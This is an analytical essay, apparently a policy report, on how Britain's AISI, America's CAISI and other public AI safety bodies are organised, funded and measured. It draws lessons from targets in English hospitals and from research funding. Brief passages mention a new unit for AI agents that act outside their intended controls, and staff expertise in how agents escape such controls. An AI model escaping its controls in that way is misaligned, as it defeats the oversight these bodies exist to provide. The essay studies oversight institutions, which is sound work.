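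The law sets out the powers and the right of appeal, but their effect on how staff spend their time is an inference. That effect should also be limited to tests that might lead to a penalty. An exploratory study of a risk that the Act doesn't mention gets no such protection. Legal caution could also distort the work, because proving that a company failed to supply a document is much easier than proving that its model is dangerous. A regulator that wants to win its cases may therefore spend more time on paperwork than the risks justify.

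CFG argued in 2024 that the AI Office was badly suited to the work of a safety institute. The Commission had designed it to enforce the Act and added the other duties later. CFG thought an office with the power to punish companies might struggle to win their trust. It also criticized the office's slow hiring. More than 104 days after its launch, the office had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist. The American institute had hired a prominent researcher as its head of AI safety within 74 days, and the British one had published a progress report and recruited several experts within 81 days.

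An office that can demand a model relies less on a company's goodwill than AISI does, which weakens the trust argument. AISI lacks that power, and it lost access in September 2026. The hiring figures measure only how quickly the bodies started, and the Commission's staff rules may have slowed recruitment more than enforcement did. Singapore also gave safety work to an existing organisation, yet CFG notes that it had already "red-teamed" a frontier model, or deliberately attacked it to find weaknesses.

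### A university or a public research institute

Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in May 2024. Universities usually promote researchers for their papers, and journals and conferences prefer papers with something new in them. Researchers therefore tend to invent tests rather than repeat someone else's. Software also gets neglected, because the student who wrote it graduates and the next student needs a project of their own.

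University researchers don't have to produce anything for a minister's speech, and they can usually publish results the government dislikes. Universities should therefore be a good place for alignment research, which may take years to earn any credit, but they should be poorly suited to maintaining test software.

Most of this is inference from how universities work in general. Araujo and colleagues found in 2024 that there wasn't enough information to say whether Singapore's centre had come to resemble the British and American institutes. Its funders may also influence its work more than its host university does. CFG lists the government's media and technology regulator as the centre's parent, and a government that pays for testing can require it in the contract, even if the university would rather reward other work.

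South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. Such laboratories employ permanent engineers, who can maintain software for longer than students can. But the laboratories depend on government projects for funding, so an engineer whose project has ended may have to move to the next one even if people still use the old tool. The AI Basic Act gives the South Korean institute a basis in law, which most of the others lack. This makes the institute harder to abolish, but it doesn't ensure that anyone there will do work such as checking a benchmark.

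### Secretariats and research networks

Several ministries share Japan's institute, and sources differ on its parent body. Araujo and colleagues place it under the government's science and technology council, while CFG names the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency where the institute has its office. Each ministry has its own responsibilities to protect, so they can most easily agree on products that bind nobody. The institute's early work fits this pattern. CFG mostly describes work on evaluation design, possible standards and international coordination, and Araujo and colleagues describe the institute's approach to standards as light-touch.

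That could be a sensible division of labour. A small secretariat can spread good methods without paying for a laboratory, and Iyer notes that Japan modelled its AI guidelines on a NIST framework. But this relies on someone else doing the measurement work properly. If NIST's methods contained a mistake, a secretariat with few researchers would probably copy it.

France had a testing centre in 2024, which CFG lists under Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory. In January 2025 the government grouped Inria and LNE with its cybersecurity agency and a team of digital experts to form INESIA, the national institute for the evaluation and security of AI. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry coordinate it. INESIA is not a separate legal body, so its members' staff still work for their original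 employers.

This arrangement brings in people who already know how to validate a measurement, as LNE's engineers do for industrial products. But it can also easily leave no one responsible for shared work. If four organisations use the same test software, each has a reason to wait for another to repair it. The coordinating offices can ask for repairs but may have no engineers of their own to do them. It isn't documented whether this problem has occurred at INESIA.

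Canada and India rely more on outside researchers. Canada's institute, which opened in November 2024, belongs to the innovation ministry. It pays for research through CIFAR, a research charity that funds academics, and through the National Research Council, the government's own laboratory. India was still consulting the public when Iyer wrote about it in October 2024, and it announced its institute the following January. The institute has a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre commissions work from universities and other partners.

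In a network, the ministry gets public credit when it announces a call for proposals and again when it announces the winners. The researchers then work for years, and their reputations depend on the papers they publish. Neither side gains much from maintaining the software after the grant ends. A ministry could fix this by paying for maintenance, but a small central team may struggle to judge which tools deserve the money.

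Networks make it harder for one minister to suppress a result, because the researchers have other employers and often other funding. But the government learns less about how to do the testing. A ministry also can't easily share state secrets or an unreleased model with a dozen universities, so the universities can't run some tests.

### A funder at arm's length

ARIA funds research done by others. The ARIA Act 2022 made it an arm's-length body, meaning a public body that by law makes its day-to-day decisions without ministers. A minister appoints its chair and can give ARIA instructions on national security, but its own programme directors choose the projects. Ministers would need a new Act of Parliament to abolish ARIA during its first ten years, whereas the government moved AISI from one department to another by announcement.

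Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme tries to replace some test results with mathematical guarantees. A test can show that an AI system behaved safely in the cases tried, while a proof can cover every case within its assumptions. In the programme's original design, researchers write a mathematical model of a real system, such as an electricity grid, and a precise statement of what counts as safe there. An AI system then proposes a way of running the grid and a proof that this will keep it within the safe limits. A separate, much simpler program checks the proof, so nobody has to trust the AI system that wrote it. But the guarantee is only as reliable as the model of the grid, and building and checking such models is the kind of slow work that earns little credit.

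ARIA is well suited to projects like proof-checking software, which a minister looking for something to announce would be unlikely to choose. The Act lets ARIA give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure, and a programme director has several years to pursue an idea without needing quick results to publicise.

ARIA's freedom from ministers doesn't remove every bias towards impressive work. A programme director's reputation depends on a breakthrough, and repeating an evaluation that AISI has already published is unlikely to count as one. ARIA can pay for a new tool as part of a programme, but when the programme ends, the tool's users will need another funder. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the Freedom of Information Act, which spares its staff some paperwork but removes one of the few ways outsiders could learn how much of its money goes to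 upkeep.

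## Who pays, for how long, and on what terms?

Taxpayers provide most of AISI's and CAISI's funding, but on different terms. Britain has planned AISI's budget up to 2030, while Congress funds CAISI one year at a time. Both bodies also need access to companies' newest models, which their budgets don't cover. Funding terms matter for unglamorous work because a director who doesn't know next year's budget has good reason to prefer projects that finish this year.

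### Britain's £240 million

The British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became AISI. The next large sum came in the June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. It gave AISI £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, as Civil Service World reported in *Spending Review*.

In September 2026 an opinion article in Mint misread that figure as money AISI got in 2025, alongside an annual budget of about £66 million. DSIT (2025) published the actual plan in its research budgets to 2029/30. The table compares AISI with ARIA and with the National Measurement System, which pays laboratories to maintain standards for quantities such as mass and time.

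| £ million | 2025/26 | 2026/27 | 2027/28 | 2028/29 | 2029/30 | Total from 2026/27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 66 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| ARIA | 184 | 220 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 1,220 |
| National Measurement System | 130 | 131 | 139 | 143 | 145 | 558 |

The £240 million is AISI's whole planned budget for the four years from April 2026. That is £60 million a year, down from £66 million. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million for 2029/30 will buy about 16% less than AISI's £66 million did in 2025/26. AISI's website still advertised £66 million per financial year in June 2026, two months after the lower budget was due to start.

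DSIT explained in a footnote that AISI's funding was to "maintain current operations". This should help unglamorous work, because AISI doesn't have to offer something new each year to keep the money. But if companies release more models and each one needs testing, AISI may have to use a flat budget to do more tests, leaving less time for work such as repairing Inspect.

The National Measurement System's budget rises by 12% over the same period, although few voters have heard of it. Ministers can evidently protect measurement work when they plan budgets years ahead. But many industries already rely on the system's laboratories and would complain if they closed, while fewer organisations depend on AISI's tests.

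In October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, promised AISI an additional £120 million, but the announcement didn't specify the years (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). If AISI receives the money evenly over the three full years left in DSIT's plan, its annual budget will rise from the planned £60 million to £100 million. If it has to spend all the extra money in 2027/28, it will have £180 million that year and £60 million the next. AISI could hire permanent engineers in the first case, but in the second it would do better to buy equipment or sign short contracts.

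### America's $10 million

CAISI received $10 million in each of the three fiscal years to September 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Bills in Congress would raise this. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal agencies' technology. The loan covers two years, so Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million.

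A loan can pay for building new test software, but it is a poor way to pay the engineers who must maintain it after the money runs out. Agencies normally have to repay the fund. If CAISI's repayments come out of its yearly $10 million, the loan will increase its budget now and reduce it later.

Transformer reports that AISI has "almost six times" CAISI's funding, while Mint's figures imply a ratio of nearly nine. Both ratios are correct, but they compare different sums. The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gives £120 million as $161 million.

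| AISI's yearly budget | Compared with CAISI's $10m, without the loan | Compared with CAISI's $15m, with the loan |
|---|---|---|
| £66m, the 2025/26 budget | 8.9 times | 5.9 times |
| £60m, the plan from 2026/27 | 8.0 times | 5.4 times |
| £100m, if the extra £120m covers three years | 13.4 times | 8.9 times |

The best comparison for mid-2026 is between AISI's £60 million and CAISI's $15 million, a ratio of a little over five to one after currency conversion. The gap could grow much larger from 2027 if AISI's extra money arrives and Congress doesn't replace CAISI's loan.

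These ratios don't show how much testing each body can do. AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer, so its advantage in people may be smaller than its advantage in money. Part of AISI's budget goes to outside researchers, but it also has priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, most of which must come from outside its own £60 million.

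### Why one-year budgets favour short projects

The length of funding can affect which projects a director chooses. Suppose there is a one in ten chance each year of a budget cut that ends any unfinished project. A report that takes a few months is safe. A four-year research project has to survive three budget decisions after the first, and its chance of doing so is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If an unfinished project is worth nothing, the long project must be worth 37% more than the report when finished to be an equally good choice. If the yearly risk is one in five, the chance of survival falls to 51%, and the finished project must be worth almost twice as much as the report.

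A guaranteed four-year budget would remove the penalty that one-year budgets place on slow work. It would mainly benefit alignment research and large replication projects, which may produce little until they end. A repair to Inspect, by contrast, is useful as soon as an engineer finishes it, so one-year budgets harm software maintenance mainly by making it hard to offer that engineer a permanent job.

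In practice, American funding has been steadier than its formal terms suggest, and British funding has been less steady than its terms suggest. CAISI got the same $10 million three years in a row, despite a new president and a new name. But its directors couldn't have known that in advance, and would have planned around the risks they expected at the time.

DSIT called its figures a guide and planned to move money away from work that wasn't delivering the expected outcomes. Less than nine months later, the prime minister broke up DSIT. AISI's multi-year funding plan is therefore not firmly guaranteed. The plan also reflected what ministers thought AISI needed in 2025, and by the following year they had decided to increase the funding by half.

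Long funding has a drawback too, because a minister who commits money for four years gives up three chances to stop a project that isn't working. This matters most when the funder depends on the organisation itself for information, as with the NHS in Spicer's account.

### What the October 2026 Budget paid for

A chancellor presents the Budget in a speech, and so has reason to choose items that sound new. A new AI Biosecurity Lab is easier to announce than four more years of repairs to Inspect. One-off funding also suits a new building or programme better than salaries that continue every year.

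Governments can commit budget money for several years. In *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower*, the government announced £50 million over five years for the Alan Turing Institute, the national body for data science and AI. Healey could have promised AISI its £120 million in the same way.

The Budget of 28 October 2026 contained more than £700 million for AI. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported some items that the Treasury had left out of its announcement four days earlier, including the National Agentic Security Unit, which will monitor AI agents and respond when one acts outside its intended controls. The table lists the security items.

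| Item | Amount | Purpose | New or existing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £120m | Testing, research and technical standards | Existing institution |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | Using AI to detect biological threats | New institution |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | Finding weaknesses in critical infrastructure | New centre within the National Cyber Security Centre |
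| Other biosecurity work | £65m | Better surveillance and medical countermeasures | Probably additions to existing work |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | Using AI agents to defend against cyberattacks | New programme, already announced in May |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Responding to AI agents outside their controls | New institution |
| Public-service cyber security | £24m | Protecting hospitals, schools and local authorities | Improvements to existing services |

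These items add up to £479 million. New institutions get £210 million, or 44%, and additions to existing institutions and services get almost the same amount. The remaining £60 million goes to the Cyber Shield. The National Cyber Security Centre had first announced the Shield in May, according to ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026*, so Healey's announcement was the second.

This evidence is mixed on whether ministers pay only for new things. AISI, an existing institution, received more than any new one, and the Treasury mentioned technical standards, a less visible kind of work, as a purpose of that money. But none of the seven items is plainly for upkeep, and the closest, £24 million for public services, is the smallest.

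Outside security, the package mostly supported British AI companies and the use of AI in public services. The Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in promising companies, got another £140 million. The package also included £18 million for a chip design academy and £15 million for a prize. HM Treasury gave the AI Economics Institute, which studies the effects of AI on jobs and growth, £23 million over three years. Unglamorous work needs this kind of commitment, which extends an existing institution's funding for a stated period.

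The theory better fits the government's roadmap for third-party assurance, meaning checks on AI systems by independent firms. *Budget Bytes*, a review of the package by the trade association techUK, points out that the roadmap has no dedicated funding, although firms can seek some money for assurance through a procurement scheme. techUK is helping to carry out the roadmap, so it has an interest in seeing it funded. It had also lobbied for AISI's funding increase, which it welcomed as a win.

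The National Agentic Security Unit could weaken AISI by hiring its staff. The unit will need people who understand how AI agents escape their controls, and AISI employs many of the few such people in the British government. Two weeks before the Budget, Narayan had asked AISI to work with other public bodies on responding to these incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. AISI's staff could return to other work if the new unit takes over that job, but if both bodies do it, AISI may have to continue with fewer people.

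### Competing with private salaries

Pay also makes it harder for these bodies to recruit. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods of public service. He also agreed that CAISI would benefit from more money.

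Kratsios gave no salary figures. If an experienced researcher costs $500,000 a year at private rates, twenty of them would use up CAISI's whole yearly appropriation and leave nothing for computing, managers or travel. CAISI therefore has to find people who will accept much lower pay, or employ very few.

AISI has more room to recruit, and it has hired people from the companies it tests. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chair, Hogarth, is a technology investor. By June 2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff.

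Some AISI researchers presumably accept lower pay because they care about the mission, as Besley and Ghatak's theory predicts. The job may also give them access to unreleased models from several competing companies, whereas a researcher at OpenAI sees only OpenAI's. Losing access to new models would therefore hurt AISI's recruitment as well as its reports.

Low pay probably harms unglamorous work more than visible work. A researcher on a two-year stint has time to test several models and publish the results, which will help them get their next job. They have less reason to write careful documentation for software that someone else will maintain.

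Short tours also have advantages, because people who have just left a company know how it trains its current models and where its tests are weak, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. A sensible body might therefore use short-term staff to test new models and spend more of its limited salary budget on keeping a few experienced engineers. It would need secure funding to keep them.

### Models and credits from companies

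Companies give public AI safety bodies in-kind support. AISI's website lists among its resources early access to unreleased models and privileged access to how companies develop them. No government accounts show what this access is worth.

Access can also depend on politicians. After the White House blocked AISI's access in September 2026, Narayan, a minister, lobbied to restore it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. AISI's scientists now owe part of their access to him, which may make it harder for them to refuse the next time he wants a quick result to announce.

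The AI Biosecurity Lab will depend on companies in another way, through up to £200 million in credits (prepaid use of AI models) promised by OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab can spend the credits only on the donors' own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’*. At face value, the credits could be worth twice the government's £100 million. They will probably cost the companies less than that, because running a model usually costs less than customers pay.

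Credits also affect what a laboratory does. A lab can use them to run a model a million times cheaply, but not to pay a biologist to check the answers, so it may produce more automated results than its staff can validate. If its staff write all their software for two companies' models, the government may have to pay full price for those models once the credits run out, or pay engineers to adapt the software to other models.

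This arguably creates a conflict of interest, because AISI tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the same government that will receive their credits. A report that embarrasses one of the companies could put a £200 million gift at risk, and officials could recognise this without any threat from the company. Outsiders therefore have less reason to trust a favourable finding, even if it is honest.

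The companies also want to sell to the state. When the government renamed AISI in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei welcomed the chance to explore how its Claude models could help government agencies, and said Anthropic would keep working with AISI on evaluations, as quoted in ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established*. Free credits could also help a supplier, because officials who learn to work with one company's models may later prefer to buy them.

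A similar dispute has already reached Parliament. Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to keep his public post. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage by having the person withdraw from certain decisions. A chair can at least withdraw, but a laboratory can't withdraw from every decision that affects the companies whose models it uses each day.

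The case for accepting company support is that only the developer can provide an unreleased model. A public body that refused all such support would have to wait for the public release, when its warnings might come too late to prevent harm. Paying for access would not make the body independent, because the company could still refuse to sell.

There is also some evidence that AISI's close relations with companies haven't stopped it from finding faults. Transformer reports that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with its Mythos and Fable models, list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered. But the companies were willing to publish these findings, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen if AISI found a fault that a company wanted to hide or that would delay an important release.

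The argument from necessity is much stronger for model access than for credits, which a government can replace with money. Buying £200 million of model use at full price would have been expensive in a £700 million package, but the lab could have started with less, or the government could have negotiated a discount. The government accepted the credits because they were cheap, which is reasonable but a weaker justification than having no alternative.

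The Treasury describes the lab's job as detecting biological threats, which doesn't require it to judge OpenAI or Anthropic, so the conflict of interest over credits is less direct than it first appears. The risk would grow if ministers later asked the lab whether those companies' models help people make biological weapons. It would also depend on whether a donor can cancel unused credits after an unwelcome finding, and the Treasury's announcement didn't include the terms.

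## What happens when such bodies are judged by targets?

The British government appears to have published no performance targets for AISI. The American government has proposed one measure for CAISI, the number of reports it publishes. Hospitals and universities have worked under targets for much longer. Their experience suggests that a target with consequences usually raises the number it counts, sometimes by a lot, but that work nobody counts can suffer as a result.

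### What the published goals count

DSIT, AISI's parent department until July 2026, agreed a plan with its goals for 2025/26 but didn't publish it. In its annual report, DSIT (2026) tracked twelve indicators, such as broadband coverage and the number of new billion-dollar companies, none of which covers AISI. It put AISI under "technology you can trust", where the only indicator is the share of adults who recently came across potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share could stay the same however well or badly AISI did its job.

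The annual report credits AISI with testing more than 30 advanced models, publishing its first Frontier AI Trends Report, securing access agreements with the main developers and growing to over 100 technical staff. The department's top official, Emran Mian, also praised Inspect as an international reference point. But DSIT gave no target for any of these achievements, so readers can't tell whether the institute tested more or fewer models than it had planned.

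AISI's own annual review has the same gap. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, listed ten achievements. Several include large numbers, such as 76,000 participants in a study of persuasion and 62,000 vulnerabilities found in an exercise with the company Grey Swan. These numbers measure the scale of the work but not its results. The number of vulnerabilities that companies fixed would be closer to a result. Beaumont says AISI helped get some fixed but doesn't say how many.

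The review also gives some credit to unglamorous work. The third achievement it lists is making evaluation more scientific, through statistical methods for judging how reliable an evaluator is and studies of how robust existing benchmarks are. Like most of the ten items, this one includes no figure for the work done. The review set no 2026 goals for this or any other work.

Even the simplest count is hard to interpret. Beaumont in December 2025 and DSIT in July 2026 both gave a total of more than 30 models, but neither explained whether two versions of a model count twice, or whether a one-day test counts as much as a one-month test. This ambiguity does little harm while nobody is judged on the number, but it would matter a great deal if the number became a target.

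The American measure is more precise. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST requests another $16 million a year for CAISI, on top of a base of $11 million. The request's only performance measure is the number of published "rapid testing and evaluation reports" on frontier models.

| Fiscal year | Reports with the extra money | Reports without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 8 | 4 |
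| 2028 | 10 | 4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 5 |
| 2030 | 12 | 5 |
| 2031 | 12 | 5 |

These figures are part of a request that Congress may not grant. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* (June 2026) reported that the House and Senate were still working on the budget. The House's version gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the White House wanted, and the slides don't show how much of that money would go to CAISI.

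Over five years, the extra money would come to about $80 million and produce 31 extra reports, or about $2.6 million per report. Much of the money would probably pay for work the measure doesn't count. NIST also wants the money to improve its testing methods and benchmarks, and the 34 new positions include six computer scientists and IT specialists who could maintain software. CAISI would still meet its only target if it published its eight reports and spent nothing on better benchmarks.

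The measure counts only the final reports, not the work of building the tests behind them. IFP, an American think tank, estimated what it would cost CAISI to do everything the government has asked of it. Developing evaluations and standards would cost $24.6 million, almost twice the $13.7 million for monitoring AI systems and running evaluations.

The same budget request would cut NIST's fundamental and applied metrology, the science of measurement, by about a fifth. The White House would probably have made the same choice with a different performance measure or none, because it wanted to cut most of NIST's programmes and had made AI a political priority. The request therefore isn't clear evidence that targets make counted work grow at the expense of uncounted work.

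### Deadlines as targets

Some targets are deadlines. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developers of powerful models. On the 270th day, 26 July 2024, the American institute published a first draft of its guidelines on preventing the misuse of such models. The deadline made the staff publish something on time, and anyone could check that they had, but only specialists could judge how much work the draft still needed.

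AISI has worked to diplomatic deadlines. It provided the secretariat for an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and promised the final version before the Paris summit of February 2025. The report appeared about two weeks before the summit. Reviewing existing research suits a deadline fairly well, because the reviewers can leave out questions they haven't settled. Replicating a result is harder to schedule, because nobody knows beforehand whether the first attempt will agree with the original, and a mismatch can lead to a month of argument about the cause.

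The table sorts the published goals and figures by what they measure.

| Goal or figure | What it measures | Does it have a target? |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's published reports on frontier models | Quantity of output | Yes, in a budget request |
| AISI's tested models | Quantity of output | No |
| Projects funded by AISI's Alignment Project, 60 by February 2026 | Quantity of grants | No |
| AISI's technical staff | Size of the body | No |
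| The international report before the Paris summit | Delivery on time | Yes, a date |
| Adults who saw potentially harmful content online | A result, but hardly one AISI can affect | No |
| Vulnerabilities that companies fixed because of a test | A result | No published figure |
| Replications, errors found in a body's own tests, upkeep of tools | Unglamorous work | No published figure |

AISI's founding mission, to minimise surprise from advances in AI, describes an outcome, but the government has never published a way to measure it. AISI could record its forecasts of what new models will be able to do and later compare them with what happened. This would reward staff for the accuracy of their tests rather than the number, although they could improve their score by making only safe predictions.

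### What targets did to English hospitals

The English health service shows how much targets can achieve and how people get around them. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, studied the "star ratings" introduced in 2001. Each year the government gave every hospital, ambulance service and similar organisation a public score based on about 50 kinds of target, with special emphasis on a few. By the middle of the decade the system covered about 600 organisations. Managers with poor scores faced public embarrassment and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are a useful comparison because they had no comparable system of ratings and sanctions.

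Reported waiting times fell sharply. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, even though more people were using them. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission, according to official figures. The share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

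Ambulance services show that a target may do little until someone's job depends on it. Since 1996 they had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet in 1999/2000 some managed only about 40%. The government made this a key target for the star ratings in 2002/03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%. A number in a budget document, such as CAISI's eight reports, may likewise have little effect unless Congress or the White House acts on it.

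Some of the reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. Accurate records would show the number of calls falling fairly smoothly as response times got longer, but some services had a spike at exactly eight minutes and hardly any calls just after it. The services also decided which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10% to over 50%.

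Hospitals found other ways to meet their targets. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances, because the four-hour clock didn't start until they came in. A hospital that had to move emergency patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours could put the trolley in a hallway and count it as a bed. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring them. In 2004/05, hospitals reported dealing with 96% of emergency patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said the same.

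The worst documented harm, an example of the multitask problem, involved work that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Repeating an old AI evaluation is like a follow-up appointment, in that nobody notices it was skipped until something has gone wrong.

Bevan and Hood concluded that they couldn't tell how much of the reported improvement was real. The journalist Nicholas Timmins had no doubt that the targets worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily", but he was quoted by LSE, which employed Bevan and was advertising the value of his research. Still, a large part of the fall was probably real. Auditors who checked 41 hospital organisations found reporting errors in 19 but deliberate misreporting in only three, too few to explain why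 long waits vanished in England and remained common in Wales.

### Which of these lessons apply to AI safety bodies?

Shorter waits benefit patients, so an honest hospital manager who pursued the waiting-time target would usually help them. But CAISI's target is for reports on models, which are useful only if they are accurate and somebody uses them. An honest director could pursue that target and publish twelve accurate reports that nobody needed.

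The government could also compare hundreds of hospitals with one another. Britain has only one AISI, and foreign institutes have different jobs and budgets, so a minister who learns that AISI tested 15 models in a year will probably compare the figure with the previous year's. Bevan and Hood describe how Soviet factory managers responded when planners did this. The managers learned to beat the plan by 5% but never by 25%, because a very good year meant a harder target the next. If CAISI had finished its twelve reports by July, its director would have a similar reason to save the thirteenth for October, when the new fiscal year starts.

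AISI's small size makes some kinds of cheating harder. An ambulance service could alter a few hundred response times among many thousands, but AISI couldn't invent a test of a famous model, because the developer would know. A committee of MPs could read every report AISI publishes in a year, but would find it harder to judge whether the tests were sound. Like an ambulance service, AISI supplies most of the evidence used to judge it, and far fewer outsiders can check an AI evaluation than a waiting list.

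How staff respond to targets also depends on their character. Bevan and Hood distinguish "saints", who report their own failures, from "honest triers", who neither volunteer their failures nor hide them, and "reactive gamers", who share the government's aims but manipulate the target when they can. One London hospital, an example of the saints, twice drew attention to poor results in its heart and lung transplant programme and chose to suspend the work. AISI, though under no target, behaved similarly when it disclosed the misconfigured router in its Zero Energy test. Targets could discourage this honesty if staff who report their own faults see others rewarded for keeping quiet. Since AISI recruits many people who care about its mission, it may have more of this honesty to lose than most public bodies.

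AI also changes much faster than hospital care. A four-hour wait meant the same thing in 2004 as in 2002, but the models that CAISI will test in 2031 may have little in common with those of 2026. NIST's measure works only if a report is still a sensible unit of work by then. If each model takes ten times as much effort to test, a target of twelve reports will encourage shallow testing. If automated agents do most of the testing, twelve will be far too few.

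### How scientists respond to deadlines and counts

Studies of scientists may be a better guide than studies of hospitals, because AISI's staff do research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared two ways of funding American life scientists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, chooses promising people, lets them work on what they like and tolerates early failure. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, pays for projects with defined deliverables, reviews them after a few years and is less forgiving of failure when scientists apply for renewal.

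HHMI picks scientists who are likely to succeed anyway, so the study compared them with NIH-funded scientists who had been similarly successful, giving more weight to those who most resembled HHMI's choices. It looked at how each group's work changed after the HHMI appointments. The HHMI scientists went on to produce highly cited papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group and moved into newer lines of research.

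In the version published in 2011, the HHMI scientists wrote about 40% more papers than expected and nearly twice as many of the most cited 1%. They also published about a third more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both successes and failures suggests that they took bigger risks, because their work should have improved across the board if HHMI had only been good at spotting future stars. The comparison still can't rule out that HHMI saw promise that the scientists' records didn't show, or that its money and prestige helped as much as its patience.

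Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe nobody will punish them for failing in the short term. That is a strong argument against yearly targets for slow work such as alignment research.

The study gives much less support for using freedom to protect maintenance and replication. The HHMI scientists used their freedom to explore something new, as most ambitious researchers would. If AISI abolished every target and gave its staff five years of secure funding, some might repeat old evaluations, but more would probably start a project they had wanted to do. Defined deliverables may work better for maintenance, since a manager can check whether Inspect works with each new model.

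Tolerance of failure is also less suitable for urgent tests. A biologist whose experiment fails can try again next year, but if AISI's test of a dangerous model fails, the company may release the model before staff can repeat the test. Long-term funding that tolerates failure therefore suits a public AI safety body's less urgent work better than it suits the body as a whole.

Research assessment, in which governments pay universities according to their output, is the closest parallel to CAISI's measure. Linda Butler studied the Australian version in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* (2003). From the early 1990s, the government allocated part of universities' research money by the number of publications they produced, with little attention to quality. Australia's share of the papers in a major international index rose by about 25% in a decade. Over a similar period,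 the country fell from sixth to tenth among eleven rich countries in how often other researchers cited its papers.

Butler considered other explanations, including changes in which journals the index covered, and compared two universities that had managed their research differently. She concluded that academics were responding to the formula by publishing more papers with less influence. Her study became a standard warning against counting papers.

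Butler's analysis may have been wrong about quality. Van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandström repeated it with data covering a longer period in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?* (2017). They found that the quantity and citation impact of Australia's research had risen after the change, and that a reconstruction of Butler's data gave little support for a decline. The dispute is partly about timing, since citations take years to build up and the formula didn't start everywhere at once. Both sides agree that Australia's output grew, so a report target for CAISI would probably produce more reports, but the Australian evidence doesn't settle whether they would be worse.

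This episode is also a good argument for replication. People cited Butler's result in debates about research policy for fourteen years before this reanalysis challenged it. Under a target based on the number of papers, the reanalysis would have counted the same as any routine study.

### If every major model had to pass through AISI

Suppose a minister told AISI to test every major model before its release. The target sounds sensible, because the government founded AISI to prevent surprises from untested models. It would also give the minister a reason to help AISI get access, since a company that refused would make the government break a public promise.

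The target would protect at least one kind of unglamorous work. AISI can't test many models quickly unless its software is reliable, so a serious fault in Inspect would put the target at risk within days. Its managers would have a strong reason to fix such faults and automate tests that staff now run by hand. They would have less reason to check whether a test measures the right thing, because a flawed test counts as much toward the target as a sound one.

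In an invented example, a team has 100 staff-weeks in a quarter. Each model takes 12 staff-weeks to test, and checking the results thoroughly takes another 8. If companies release eight models that quarter, the team can test and thoroughly check five, or test all eight and have only four staff-weeks left for checking, which is half a week per model. The assumed chance of a report being seriously misleading is one in 20 if it is fully checked and one in five if it is barely checked.

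| | All eight models | Five models, fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| Staff-weeks spent on checking | 4 | 40 |
| Expected sound reports | 6.4 | 4.75 |
| Expected misleading reports | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Score on the target | 100% | 63% |

The target may be reasonable here, because testing all eight models produces more sound reports than testing five. But it also produces more than six times as many misleading ones, and a reader can't tell which they are. Testing eight is better only if a misleading report does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as a sound report does good. Above that threshold, the team should test five and miss its target. A report that wrongly reassures the government about a dangerous model could easily do more harm than that, while a false alarm that the developer corrects within a week might do less.

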